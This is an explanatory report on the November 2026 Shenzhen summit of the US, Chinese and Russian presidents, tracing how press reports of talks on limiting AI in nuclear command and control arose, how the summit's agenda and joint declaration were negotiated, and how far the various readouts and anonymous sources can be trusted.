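# AI and nuclear weapons on the agenda of the US, China and Russia summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

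## The Shenzhen summit and the terms needed to follow it

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump of the United States, Xi Jinping of China and Vladimir Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen, in southern China, where they had come for the yearly summit of APEC, a trade forum for the Asia-Pacific region. Eight days earlier the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that officials of the three countries were discussing limits on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sphere, and that AI in the command of nuclear forces was among the few subjects on which agreement looked possible. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) gives an English account of that story. The leaders agreed on a four-point Declaration toward Peace, in which they reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads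 of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

### APEC and its sidelines

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), founded in 1989, has 21 members around the Pacific and exists to make trade and investment between them easier. The members decide by consensus, and their decisions are not binding. APEC says that, unlike the World Trade Organization, it requires no treaty obligations of its members. Their leaders meet once a year at the Economic Leaders' Meeting, which a different member usually hosts each time. Officially the members are "economies", not states, which lets Hong Kong and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) take part alongside the People's Republic of China.

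Nuclear weapons have no place on a programme like that, because APEC "does not deal with geopolitical issues", according to its introductory brochure. The three presidents therefore met on the sidelines, the diplomatic term for meetings that leaders arrange during a large conference but outside its programme. The other 18 members took no part in the meeting and had no say over its subjects. *Ушаков* (Мулько, 2026), a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, gave the venue and time as the Kylin Villa, a hotel complex, at 14:30 local time.

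APEC suited a three-way summit because the US, China and Russia are its only members with nuclear weapons. At the United Nations Security Council, they sit with Britain and France, two nuclear powers that would have had good grounds to ask to take part. China was also hosting APEC for the first time in 12 years, according to CNA's *‘Speed dating for heads of state’* (2026), so Xi was at home and the other two had an ordinary reason to come. The choice of country mattered more for Putin than for Trump. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest more than three years ago, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China is not a member of the court and has no duty to carry out the warrant.

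Before Shenzhen, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had never met as a group of three without other leaders present, though they knew each other well from meetings in pairs. *Putin, Trump, Xi to meet at APEC* (Madhani, Wu and Isachenkov, 2026), an Associated Press story, counts more than 40 meetings between Putin and Xi since 2013, seven between Trump and Putin, and eight between Trump and Xi, including a state visit to Washington in September 2026. All three had also attended the same larger gatherings, such as the APEC summit in Da Nang in 2017. According to the same story, Beijing was the least certain of the three capitals that the meeting was worth holding, while the Kremlin valued the sight of Putin on a level with the other two for its own sake.

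### From agenda to readout

Presidents do little of the negotiating at a meeting like this. Interpreting between three languages leaves little time for discussion in an afternoon, and no leader wants the meeting to end in an open quarrel. Officials (the "working level" in press reports) therefore do most of the work in advance, and they have to settle an agenda and a protocol before the leaders meet.

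The agenda is the list of subjects the leaders will discuss. The protocol is the set of rules for running the meeting, including who chairs it, who speaks first and for how long, how many aides attend, and when the cameras leave. Лаврентьева (2026), in *Россия, США и Китай обсуждают контроль над ИИ в сфере ядерных вооружений*, quoted the Hong Kong newspaper's sources, who described "several weeks" of exchanges about both.

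In diplomacy, "protocol" can also mean a written agreement that supplements a treaty, and at least one version of the story uses it in this sense. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state agency, translates the word as *yidingshu*, the Chinese term for such a document. A reader could easily conclude that the three governments were drafting something to sign. The Russian and English accounts don't support this, and the translator probably made a mistake.

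Any of the three governments can keep a subject off the agenda, so the easiest course for officials is to remove whatever divides them. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reported that they had dropped the war in Ukraine and that, according to Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov, China opposed including nuclear disarmament. This process favours subjects that look harmless to all three governments, which may not be the ones any of them cares about most.

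Officials also draft the text that the leaders will issue at the end. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov told journalists that Russia had passed its thoughts on the wording to China, China had offered its own, and Washington's reaction was still coming in, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия передала КНР соображения по заявлению Путина, Си Цзиньпина и Трампа* (2026). He said it remained to be seen what the three could agree on. The agenda was also still being worked on that day, as Мулько reported. On 18 November Peskov expected work on the statement to continue until the last moment, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков рассказал о работе над заявлением Путина, Трампа и Си Цзиньпина* (2026). The next day, in Kommersant's *Песков анонсировал публикацию документа по итогам встречи Путина, Трампа и Си* (2026), he promised publication within the hour.

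The newspaper's sources were describing a negotiation that had eight days left to run. AI may have been dropped from the draft declaration during those eight days, or it may have been discussed without ever reaching a draft. Ushakov did not tell journalists what the drafts contained, and the finished text does not show whether AI was deleted or, if it was, which government asked for the deletion.

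A declaration of this sort is a political statement that the leaders adopt without ratification by any parliament. A government that later ignores it breaks no treaty. "Communiqué" and "joint statement" mean much the same thing (Ushakov had been expecting a "common communiqué"), and the choice among the three terms depends mostly on how solemn the occasion should sound.

The Chinese government's English copy of the agreed declaration puts China first in the title and names Xi before the other leaders. The White House's copy, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), puts the United States and Trump first. This follows a diplomatic custom called the *alternat*, in which each party puts itself first in its own copy. The copies also use different titles for Xi. He is "President" in the Chinese copy and "State Chairman" in the American one, which is closer to the literal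 Chinese. These differences don't affect the substance of the declaration.

After the meeting, governments publish readouts, which are their own summaries of a call or a meeting. The other side does not have to approve a readout, so it contains what the government publishing it wants the public to notice. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин совместно с В. Путиным и Д. Трампом провел эпохальную встречу* (2026), a Russian-language account from China's state news agency, resembles a readout. Its first sentence describes Xi presiding over an "epochal" meeting, and after a short summary of the results, the article quotes at length Xi's remarks on the responsibilities of great powers.

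Leaders' press conferences need the same caution. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that the three countries had "formally agreed that nuclear conflict must never be allowed to happen", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). The declaration uses the verb "reaffirmed", which means that the three governments had endorsed the principle before, although Trump's wording makes it sound like a new commitment. Putin, by contrast, acknowledged to journalists that the document set no ambitious goals, Reuters reported.

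Trump also said, according to Reuters, that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. Nothing in the joint text corresponds to this. His statement is decent evidence that he wanted the subject on the public record, but it is no evidence of what Russia accepted, since he described an understanding only between himself and Xi.

Anonymous briefings are even weaker sources, though they are sometimes accurate. Madhani and colleagues reported that a senior US official, speaking anonymously before the meeting, told reporters not to expect any agreements. That forecast was reasonably accurate if "agreement" means something binding, but less so if a joint declaration counts.

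### Nuclear command and control

The key phrase in the November reports was "nuclear command and control". It covers the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order.

Suppose that an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of a rocket rising from another country's territory. Computers at a warning centre estimate the type of missile and its course, and the officers on duty judge whether the signal comes from an attack, a test, a space launch or a sensor fault. Some minutes later, a ground radar may also detect the object. Radar works on a different physical principle, so the two sensors are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. If the officers still believe that an attack is under way, they connect the head of state and the senior commanders on a secure line. The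 commanders explain what they know and which responses planners have prepared. The head of state decides whether to fire and, if so, confirms his or her identity with a code. A headquarters then sends the order as a short coded message, by several separate routes, to submarines, bombers and missile crews, who check it against their own codes before they launch.

A missile from another continent needs about half an hour to arrive, and the steps before the decision use up a good part of that time. (The sequence here is roughly the American one. Other states arrange things differently, and all of them keep a great deal secret.)

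Everything in the example belongs to nuclear command and control, including the training of the officers and the rules for waking the president. Specialists often write NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) when they want to name the communications links as well. The part that runs from the satellite to the judgment that an attack is under way is called early warning. The whole system must meet two demands that can conflict. The weapons must fire whenever the legitimate leader orders it, even during an attack, and they must never fire otherwise. Extra locks and checks help meet the second demand but can interfere with the first.

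A phrase like "AI in nuclear command and control" could refer to anything from software that sorts satellite images to a machine that gives the launch order. Most public discussion is about the launch order, and people who object to a machine giving it invoke the principle of human control, which is that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. People disagree about how far this principle also applies to the steps before that decision.

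### Arms control and risk reduction

News reports on the summit used several terms for what governments can do about nuclear weapons, and whether Shenzhen counts as a success depends on the differences between them.

Arms control means negotiated limits on the number, type or deployment of weapons, usually with some way to check that each side complies. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, capped the long-range nuclear weapons that each country could deploy and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. It expired in February 2026.

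Risk reduction tries to make a nuclear war by accident or misjudgement less likely without changing the arsenals. Under a 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow, each tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and gives the launch area and where the missile will come down. Officers in the other country's warning centre then have a harmless explanation when a satellite detects the exhaust. The agreement does not limit how many missiles either country can have.

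The two overlap somewhat, because inspections under an arms control treaty also calm fears, and calmer officers make fewer mistakes. But limits on weapons are much harder for a government to agree to politically. It must accept a ceiling on its own strength and let foreigners in to check, whereas a notification only requires it to send a message.

Disarmament goes further than either and means giving weapons up. Trump seemed to have this in mind at the start of the meeting when he said, according to Reuters, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." Since his first term, Trump has pushed for a treaty among the three powers to reduce their arsenals, which is arms control, and China has consistently refused to negotiate one. In Shenzhen, the three leaders agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. A promise to keep AI away from the decision to launch would also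 have been risk reduction, since it would not have taken any warhead out of service. That probably helps explain why officials could consider it while China was refusing to talk about numbers.

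## What the three governments were reported to be negotiating

The Wall Street Journal reported that Putin proposed the three-way meeting to Trump in a phone call on 9 October, hoping it would lead, among other things, to a deal ending the war in Ukraine on terms favourable to Moscow. Trump said publicly that he was open to a meeting, but "not so much for Ukraine" as to talk about nuclear weapons. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, gives both positions in its summary of the Journal's reporting, *U.S., China, and Russia can’t agree on format for leaders’ meeting* (2026). Neither man gave AI as a reason to meet, and it became prominent in the coverage only in the second week of November.

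For most of October it was unclear whether the meeting would happen. According to headlines listed beside Лаврентьева's story on the state news site Vesti, Peskov commented on its chances on 19 October, and on 3 November he thought the three governments might agree on it soon. On 23 October, Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko said that the agenda must not be one-sided. By then Trump had announced the subject he wanted, which differed from the one Putin wanted. On 8 November Peskov said that Moscow, Washington and Beijing were discussing the agenda, according to Kommersant's *WSJ: США и Китай спорят о формате встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина* (2026).

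### Beijing's demand for a script

On 9 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing could not agree on how to run the meeting. According to its sources, Beijing wanted each leader to read out a prepared statement, with hardly any time for discussion, whereas the Trump administration wanted a conversation. An unnamed Chinese official told the newspaper that Xi would meet the other two leaders together, and would even discuss Ukraine, if the three governments agreed on the agenda and the outcome in advance. Otherwise, Beijing preferred to hold separate meetings with each visitor. It also refused to take part in three-way talks on nuclear arms.

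Xi had good reason to want a script, because Trump had been saying for weeks that he would raise nuclear weapons, and in a free conversation Xi might have had to turn him down in front of Putin. *Пекин и Вашингтон спорят по формату предстоящего саммита Путина, Си и Трампа* (Белкин, 2026) reports that Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state who now chairs a consultancy, told the Journal that the meeting was very risky and highly unpredictable for Xi. Campbell spoke on the record, but he was judging the talks from outside government.

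The Journal's report changed a little as other outlets passed it on. Meduza reported that Beijing wanted as little room as possible for discussion, while Kommersant's *В процессе подготовки саммита Си, Путина и Трампа обнаружились новые сложности* (2026) reported that it wanted none. Kommersant also presented the separate meetings as the Journal's own guess about what would happen if the talks failed, whereas Meduza described them as Beijing's preference. These differences are small, but they matter because most of what circulated about AI two days later was also second-hand.

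China's condition that the result be fixed in advance probably helps explain why AI came up. Officials had to find something all three governments could accept before the leaders met, and they were unlikely to agree on Ukraine or limits on arsenals.

### What the South China Morning Post reported

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) published its story on 11 November. Judging by the link in Kommersant's item, the headline appears to have been about the three countries trying to "nail down" an agenda on AI and nuclear weapons in time for the APEC talks. Several later headlines in other outlets went well beyond an agenda and referred to an agreement or to controls on AI.

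One source told the newspaper that officials were concentrating on areas where the three sides could reach consensus, and gave the role of AI in nuclear command and control as the example. By this account, officials were still looking for agreement. None of the versions in other outlets explains what an agreement would have covered. It could have been a promise that a person will always make the decision to launch, a limit on AI in early warning, or just a promise to hold more talks.

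The working groups had also discussed AI in "critical weapons systems", a phrase with no settled meaning. It may cover only the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, or also conventional weapons such as drones that choose their own targets. Either way, this differs from nuclear command and control, because AI inside a weapon mostly affects what the weapon does after someone has decided to use it, such as how it finds its target.

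Another subject was a possible joint statement against nuclear war. It was the easiest item to draft because the three governments, Britain and France had already affirmed in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

Лаврентьева adds a possible agreement to ban cyberattacks that use AI against nuclear command, control and communications. Such a ban would have restricted what a government does to other countries' forces, whereas a promise of human control restricts how it runs its own. The danger behind the ban is that officers who lose contact with a warning satellite during a crisis may wrongly conclude that an enemy has blinded it before a strike, when it has in fact failed, and advise the president to fire.

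She also reports a disagreement about the arsenals. The United States wanted tighter control over all three countries' nuclear weapons. China suggested more transparency about the use of nuclear arsenals instead of talks on strategic stability. "Transparency about use" presumably means that each state explains when it would and would not use nuclear weapons. That would suit China, which says it will never use them first and is less keen to discuss how many it has.

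The SCMP's source also said that Beijing saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady its overall relations with the United States. If that is right, a pledge on AI was useful to China whether or not it affected the risk of nuclear war, and Beijing could drop the pledge with little regret if something else steadied relations equally well.

### What the other outlets kept and left out

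Each outlet that passed the SCMP story on made its own selection from it. The fullest accounts in Sputnik, Kommersant and Vesti overlap surprisingly little:

| Subject | Sputnik | Kommersant | Лаврентьева (Vesti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | Possible area of consensus | Talks aim at an agreement on AI "in the nuclear sphere" | Possible area of consensus |
| AI in critical weapons systems | Under discussion | – | – |
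| Joint statement against nuclear war | Possible | – | Possible |
| Ban on AI cyberattacks on nuclear command | – | – | Possible |
| Denuclearization | – | North Korea's is off the list | On the list of likely subjects |
| War in Ukraine | – | Off the list | – |
| China's wish for steadier relations with the US | Included | – | – |

Most of the differences are omissions, as expected in short news items. Denuclearization is harder to reconcile, because one outlet includes it on the list and another excludes it. *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* (김, 2026), in the Seoul daily Segye Ilbo, agrees with Kommersant. It reports that Ukraine and the denuclearization of the Korean peninsula had in effect given way to questions of global governance on which the three governments could agree more easily.

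The two versions probably refer to different things. Kommersant and 김 mean the removal of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Лаврентьева writes only "denuclearization", a word Trump used for the talks he wanted with Putin and Xi about their own arsenals. Officials could have dropped the subject of North Korea while the Americans kept asking for three-way talks. Even then, Лаврентьева's list includes a subject that only some of the parties wanted, since Peskov had said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China was against putting it on the agenda.

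### One report, no confirmation

The story appeared in Russian, Chinese, Korean and English, in both state media and commercial newspapers, but these reports don't independently confirm it because the outlets all took it from the SCMP, as most of them said. Izvestia's *СМИ сообщили о согласовании повестки по ИИ в ядерной сфере перед саммитом АТЭС* (2026) credits the newspaper and its sources "familiar with the situation". The summary of Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ в ядерной сфере* (2026) describes weeks of work on "the agenda and protocol" in almost the same words that Лаврентьева attributes to the SCMP's sources. Vedomosti's headline presents the talks as fact, without naming a source.

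The timing also suggests that the reports share a source. Zerkalo, a news site in Azerbaijan, published *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* (2026) seven minutes before Sputnik's Chinese version appeared. The two match nearly sentence for sentence, so both editors probably worked from the same agency copy. Zerkalo, Sputnik, 김, Kommersant, Vesti and Izvestia all published within four hours of each other on 11 November. They could have translated a story in that time, but it is unlikely that all six found their own officials to confirm it.

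A second outlet's report would confirm the SCMP's account if its reporter had reached a separate source. Kommersant and Sputnik added only remarks by named officials about the meeting in general, none of which concerned AI. Sputnik reported that Peskov had spoken of an exchange of views on the agenda. Kommersant reported Peskov's remarks on disarmament and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that Trump planned to discuss nuclear weapons with the other two leaders.

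So the claim that the three governments were negotiating about AI rests only on the SCMP's unnamed sources. There were several, according to 김. No outlet gives their nationality, though the remark about Beijing's motive suggests that at least one knew how Chinese officials were thinking. Such a source may be well informed and still have a reason to talk. A Chinese official who wanted a harmless subject at the top of the list and arms control at the bottom would have been glad to read that agreement looked likely on AI. The SCMP's record on this subject also calls for some caution. It published a similar forecast before Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2023, and that meeting produced no such pledge.

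The story may still be true. Its details are specific, and the joint statement against nuclear war did come about. There was also other evidence for the statement before the summit. On 16 November Kommersant reported from its own sources that the three sides had considered a short joint statement, though it did not know whether they would issue one. Ushakov spoke openly about the exchange of drafts the same day. But the statement was much easier to predict than the AI part of the story, so a source who was right about the statement was not necessarily right about AI.

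Between them, the named officials (Peskov, Rudenko, Rubio and Ushakov) disclosed only that the three governments were preparing a meeting, that the agenda was in dispute, that Trump wanted to talk about nuclear weapons and China did not want disarmament on the agenda, and that a text was being prepared. None of them mentions AI in the remarks these outlets quote. Ushakov spoke about the spirit of the occasion on 16 November, recalling the three countries' alliance in the Second World War, according to the Arms Control Association. The accounts of the talks on AI, the dispute over the script and the list of dropped subjects come only from anonymous sources.

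### From a script to no agenda

On Friday 13 November the White House confirmed that the three leaders would meet the following Thursday. A senior US official told reporters that Trump planned to raise the war with Iran but avoid Ukraine, according to *Putin, Trump, Xi to meet at APEC*. The official spoke on condition of anonymity, so the public still had no agenda that any of the governments had officially confirmed.

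The Financial Times then reported nearly the opposite of the Journal's story. According to Kommersant's *FT: встреча Путина, Трампа и Си пройдет без согласованной повестки* (2026), which relayed the report early on 16 November, the three countries had decided to meet without an agenda agreed in advance. The Financial Times cited one source and called this an unusual step for Xi, who normally insists on tightly managed conversations with foreign leaders. The source expected Trump to raise arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons to start a discussion, without hoping for any agreement. The US official had told reporters much the same a few days earlier, so both accounts may come from the same briefing.

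A meeting can to some extent be scripted without an agreed agenda, since the three presidents could each read out a prepared speech on a subject of their own choosing. Beijing may also have given way between the Journal's report of its demands on 9 November and the Financial Times's report a week later. If the Financial Times was right, the full Chinese demand cannot have survived, because the official who spoke to the Journal had insisted on an agreed agenda as well as a fixed result.

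"No agreed agenda" could mean that the three governments had given up on having one, as Kommersant put it, or only that they had not agreed on one yet. The Russian foreign ministry's position on 16 November fits the second meaning better, since the ministry expected negotiations over the agenda to continue until the last moment. Alternatively, Washington may have given up on an agenda while Moscow was still working on one.

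The Shenzhen meeting was partly scripted and partly open. Xinhua released a statement by Xi before it began, Trump made televised opening remarks, and officials negotiated the joint text. Afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association, Putin told journalists that the discussion had been open, which he thought none of the three had expected. His account is weak evidence that the governments had not deliberately chosen an open format three days earlier, since he had good reason to make the meeting sound livelier than it was. The most likely explanation is a compromise that gave Beijing the prepared remarks and joint text it wanted while leaving room for the open discussion Washington wanted.

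The loss of the agenda made it less likely that the leaders would discuss AI, which the SCMP had described as the subject officials hoped to agree on in advance. If there was still no agenda on 16 November, a discussion of AI was not assured, and the most likely place for it to appear was the draft declaration, which was still unfinished on 18 November. Da Wei, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expected Xi to talk about global stability and leave out Ukraine and arms control, according to Kommersant's summary of the Financial Times report. A declaration on global stability could have included a sentence on AI, but would not have needed one.

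A broader agreement on AI in weapons looked even less likely. The same morning, Kommersant reported in a headline credited to Reuters that Russia and the United States would refuse to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. If the "critical weapons systems" in the SCMP's story included autonomous weapons, those two governments were unlikely to accept limits in Shenzhen that they were rejecting elsewhere.

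The reports about which subjects were excluded also proved unreliable. The Arms Control Association found from the Chinese readout and Putin's press conference that the leaders discussed Ukraine and the Korean peninsula. Officials may well have removed both from their list, as the SCMP's sources said, but the presidents did not have to keep to it. The Association's account of the conversation also includes the Middle East, freedom of navigation, the law of the sea and the International Criminal Court, but not AI.

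## The Rubio–Wang call and the meaning of denuclearization

On 11 November, the day the South China Morning Post published its story about AI, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke by phone. Most of what the public knew about the summit preparations came from anonymous sources, but both governments published readouts of this call. According to the Reuters story *China’s foreign minister says call with Rubio was ‘positive and constructive’* (Brunnstrom and Bu, 2026), the State Department said the two men had agreed on the importance of leaders' talks to advance "goals such as peace and denuclearization". The Chinese readout includes no such agreement and no reference to nuclear weapons.

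### Two accounts of one call

The Chinese government published first. Xinhua posted the Chinese text at 23:04 Beijing time and an English version, *Chinese FM holds positive, constructive phone talks with Rubio on China-U.S. ties* (2026), a little over an hour later. Shortly before three in the morning, The Straits Times' *China’s foreign minister says call with US’ Rubio was ‘positive and constructive’* (2026) reported that there was still no American readout. The State Department had posted one on X by about eight, when Kommersant covered it. The Chinese text was therefore not a response to the American one, and its omission of denuclearization is not a rebuttal.

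The two accounts overlap on the coming summits and the general state of relations, and on little else:

| Subject | State Department | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the call | China | – |
| Three-way meeting with Russia | A possible occasion for leaders' talks | – |
| Nuclear weapons | Denuclearization as a goal of leaders' talks | – |
| AI | – | – |
| APEC | Trump's trip to Shenzhen | The two countries should support each other as hosts |
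| G20 | Xi's trip to Florida in December | The two countries should support each other as hosts |
| US–China relations | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The same phrase, and praise for Xi's September visit |

The Chinese text is mostly what Wang said and includes nothing that Rubio said. One sentence describes their discussion, as an exchange of views on China–US relations and on the interaction between the two heads of state, which leaves out Putin. The American text, which Free Press Journal's *Marco Rubio & Wang Yi Discuss Trump’s China Visit* (2026) quotes alongside the Chinese one, is mostly about what the two men discussed or agreed on. China had asked for the call, but Rubio brought up the three-way meeting, according to the headline of The Star's *Rubio raises US-China-Russia trilateral in phone call with Wang* (2026).

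The phrase "strategic stability" could mislead readers looking for references to nuclear weapons in the Chinese text. In arms control it means a situation in which neither side could gain by striking first, but since May Beijing has used it as a label for the whole relationship. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, writes that Beijing's usage is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. Washington has adopted the label but may not mean the same thing by it. In November it attached its own principles of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", while Wang's version in September was equality, respect and mutual benefit.

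Some press coverage made the agreement look firmer than it was. According to Kommersant's headline, the US and China both considered three-way meetings with Russia important, though only Washington had said so. Brunnstrom and Bu wrote that "the leaders" had agreed, which sounds like Trump and Xi, but Kommersant's translation shows that the State Department meant Rubio and Wang.

### What denuclearization could mean

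The American sentence commits China to very little. On this account, Wang agreed that conversations between leaders are important and that they can advance goals "such as" denuclearization, perhaps at "any potential" meeting with Russia, but he did not agree to negotiate. How much he conceded depends on what "denuclearization" meant. Trump had not defined it when he told reporters on 8 November that the leaders would discuss "a lot of things, including denuclearization", as quoted in Sputnik's *Trump Says He Will Discuss Denuclearization With Putin, Xi Jinping in China* (2026).

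Denuclearization, taken literally and applied to every country, means abolishing nuclear weapons. China supports that goal. In Shenzhen, Xi called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and their elimination, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026), which also notes that China is rapidly expanding its arsenal. Beijing can call for abolition while building more weapons because it treats abolition as a distant goal and expects the countries with the largest arsenals to begin disarming first. The United States can accept the goal on similar terms, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliges all three countries to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. But abolition has little support in Washington as a practical plan. Abdalla (2026), in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, reported that after the summit Trump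 cast doubt on whether the United States would even reduce its arsenal.

Diplomats more often use the word about a single country, usually North Korea. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the White House announced that he and Xi had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". When a journalist asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether this was accurate, he replied only that China's policy on the peninsula maintained "continuity and consistency". Davenport (2026), in *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*, adds that China has moved away from stressing denuclearization in recent statements, and that Kim Jong Un refuses to negotiate with Washington as long as it insists on discussing the issue. Beijing is unlikely to have agreed to this meaning in November, when officials had reportedly just dropped North Korea from the summit's agenda.

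"Denuclearization" is less likely to refer to Iran, because on 8 November Trump named ending the war in Iran and denuclearization as two separate subjects. Applied to Iran, the word would mean preventing the country from acquiring nuclear weapons. The White House announced in May that Trump and Xi agreed Iran could not have one, though Chinese statements did not affirm this.

He was probably thinking of negotiated cuts by the three powers, which China had rejected less than a month before the call. On 16 October a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about Trump's claim that he was consulting China and Russia on denuclearization. The question used the Chinese word *wuhehua*, literally "making nuclear-free". Mao answered about *hecaijun*, nuclear disarmament, which she called a special and primary responsibility of the United States because of its huge arsenal. She said China's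 forces were not remotely on the same level and that it was neither fair nor reasonable to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage", according to Sputnik. She evidently took Trump's word to mean cuts and refused them. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and gives estimates of more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, which explains her complaint about levels.

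"Denuclearization" can also mean almost any high-level conversation about nuclear danger. AP reported that in Shenzhen, Trump spoke in a single sentence of reducing the number of nuclear weapons and lowering the risk of their use. Only the first involves removing weapons. China accepted the second eight days after the call, when the three leaders agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks.

If Wang agreed to anything on 11 November, it was most likely abolition as an eventual goal or a conversation about nuclear danger. The State Department's sentence would be true in either case. Trump could also read the sentence as support for cuts, which presumably made it more appealing in Washington.

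The United States and North Korea have disagreed about the meaning of this word before. In Singapore in June 2018, Trump and Kim signed a statement committing North Korea to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The US government understood this to mean that North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea later said that the phrase also required an end to the American nuclear threat, and the talks broke down the following year.

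### Why the readouts could differ honestly

Both readouts could be accurate. Rubio may have told Wang that the president wanted to talk to Xi and Putin about peace and denuclearization, and Wang may have answered that meetings between heads of state were vital for world peace. (Wang had said something close to this in September, when he called such diplomacy the anchor of the relationship.) An American official could then fairly write that the two had agreed on the importance of leaders' talks, and a Chinese official could fairly leave the exchange out because Wang had made no commitment on nuclear weapons. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether the conversation went like this.

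They also had different reasons for their choices. Rubio worked for a president who had publicly promised to discuss denuclearization, and a sentence recording agreement on the subject made the meeting look worthwhile. Chinese officials had refused on the record in October, so if they had repeated the American word, reporters would have asked whether China had changed its mind.

Much the same had happened in May. On the way home from Beijing, Trump told reporters he had discussed denuclearization with Xi and received "a very positive response", though he added that he did not want to say anybody had committed. Wang's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to Davenport.

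### Reading the Chinese omission

Wang and Rubio may have discussed nuclear weapons even though the Chinese text does not mention them. The text also omits the three-way meeting, although Mao confirmed the next afternoon that China was in contact with the other parties about it, as reported in China Radio International's *中 외교부 “中·러·미 정상회동 관련 각측과 소통 중”* (2026). If Rubio raised the meeting on the phone, as The Star reported in its headline, Chinese officials left out a subject the two men had discussed, and they could have done the same with nuclear weapons.

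The omission is better evidence of what Beijing was willing to endorse in public. Chinese readouts do sometimes record secondary subjects and points of agreement. Xinhua's *Chinese FM holds phone talks with Rubio on high-level interactions* (2026), about a September call, ends by mentioning the Middle East "and other issues". Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China, US should stay on course* (2026), about a call on 30 June, includes Wang's warning about Taiwan and an agreement by both sides to carry out what their presidents had decided. The November text has no "other issues" and no new agreement between the ministers, which makes it somewhat less likely that Wang thought he had agreed to anything on denuclearization. This is only weak evidence, because the November text doesn't name Taiwan either, and Beijing still cared about Taiwan.

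On 16 November, after the American readout appeared, a reporter from the Japanese broadcaster NHK told Mao that the US side expected to discuss nuclear arms control and Iran, and asked what China planned to discuss. She replied that the leaders would exchange views on important questions of global peace, according to Yicai's *中方计划在中俄美元首会晤中讨论什么问题？* (2026). A month earlier she had answered a similar question with a flat refusal. China's position on cuts had probably not changed, but with Xi due to host Trump in three days, she had good reason to avoid an argument about Trump's favourite subject.

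### Whether AI came up

The Chinese readout of the call doesn't mention AI, and neither do the parts of the American one that Reuters, Kommersant and Free Press Journal reported. Brunnstrom and Bu end their story about the call with a remark that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the day before about a new US–China dialogue on AI. The Straits Times ran an earlier version of the story under a summary, labelled as AI-generated, whose last point was that both sides planned new AI talks. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that Rubio and Wang had discussed them, but neither version of the story says so.

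Both governments left AI out of their readouts, which is stronger evidence than if only one had, because their interests differ. The Trump administration was talking openly about the AI dialogue that week, so the State Department had no obvious reason to hide a general exchange about AI. But both governments might have wanted to keep quiet about an unfinished text on nuclear command and control, and the ministers might have left it to their officials. The readouts therefore suggest that AI was not a main subject of the call, but they reveal little about the working-level talks that the South China Morning Post described, and they do not support its story. On the day its sources named AI as a likely area of consensus, the agreement Washington announced was about denuclearization.

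## Trump's proposal for three-way arms control and China's refusal

Since his first term, Trump has tried to bring China into a nuclear arms treaty, and China has refused. The dispute may explain why officials turned to AI, which does not involve warhead numbers.

### From Vienna to the end of New START

In June 2020 the United States invited China to join its talks with Russia in Vienna about what should follow New START, which was due to expire in eight months, but China stayed away. The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and posted a photograph of them. Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, replied in July that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's size. The United States then sought a freeze on all US and Russian warheads, but the two governments had not reached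 an agreement when Trump left office. President Joe Biden and Putin extended New START by five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), it also allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control. According to the Arms Control Association, China chose not to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

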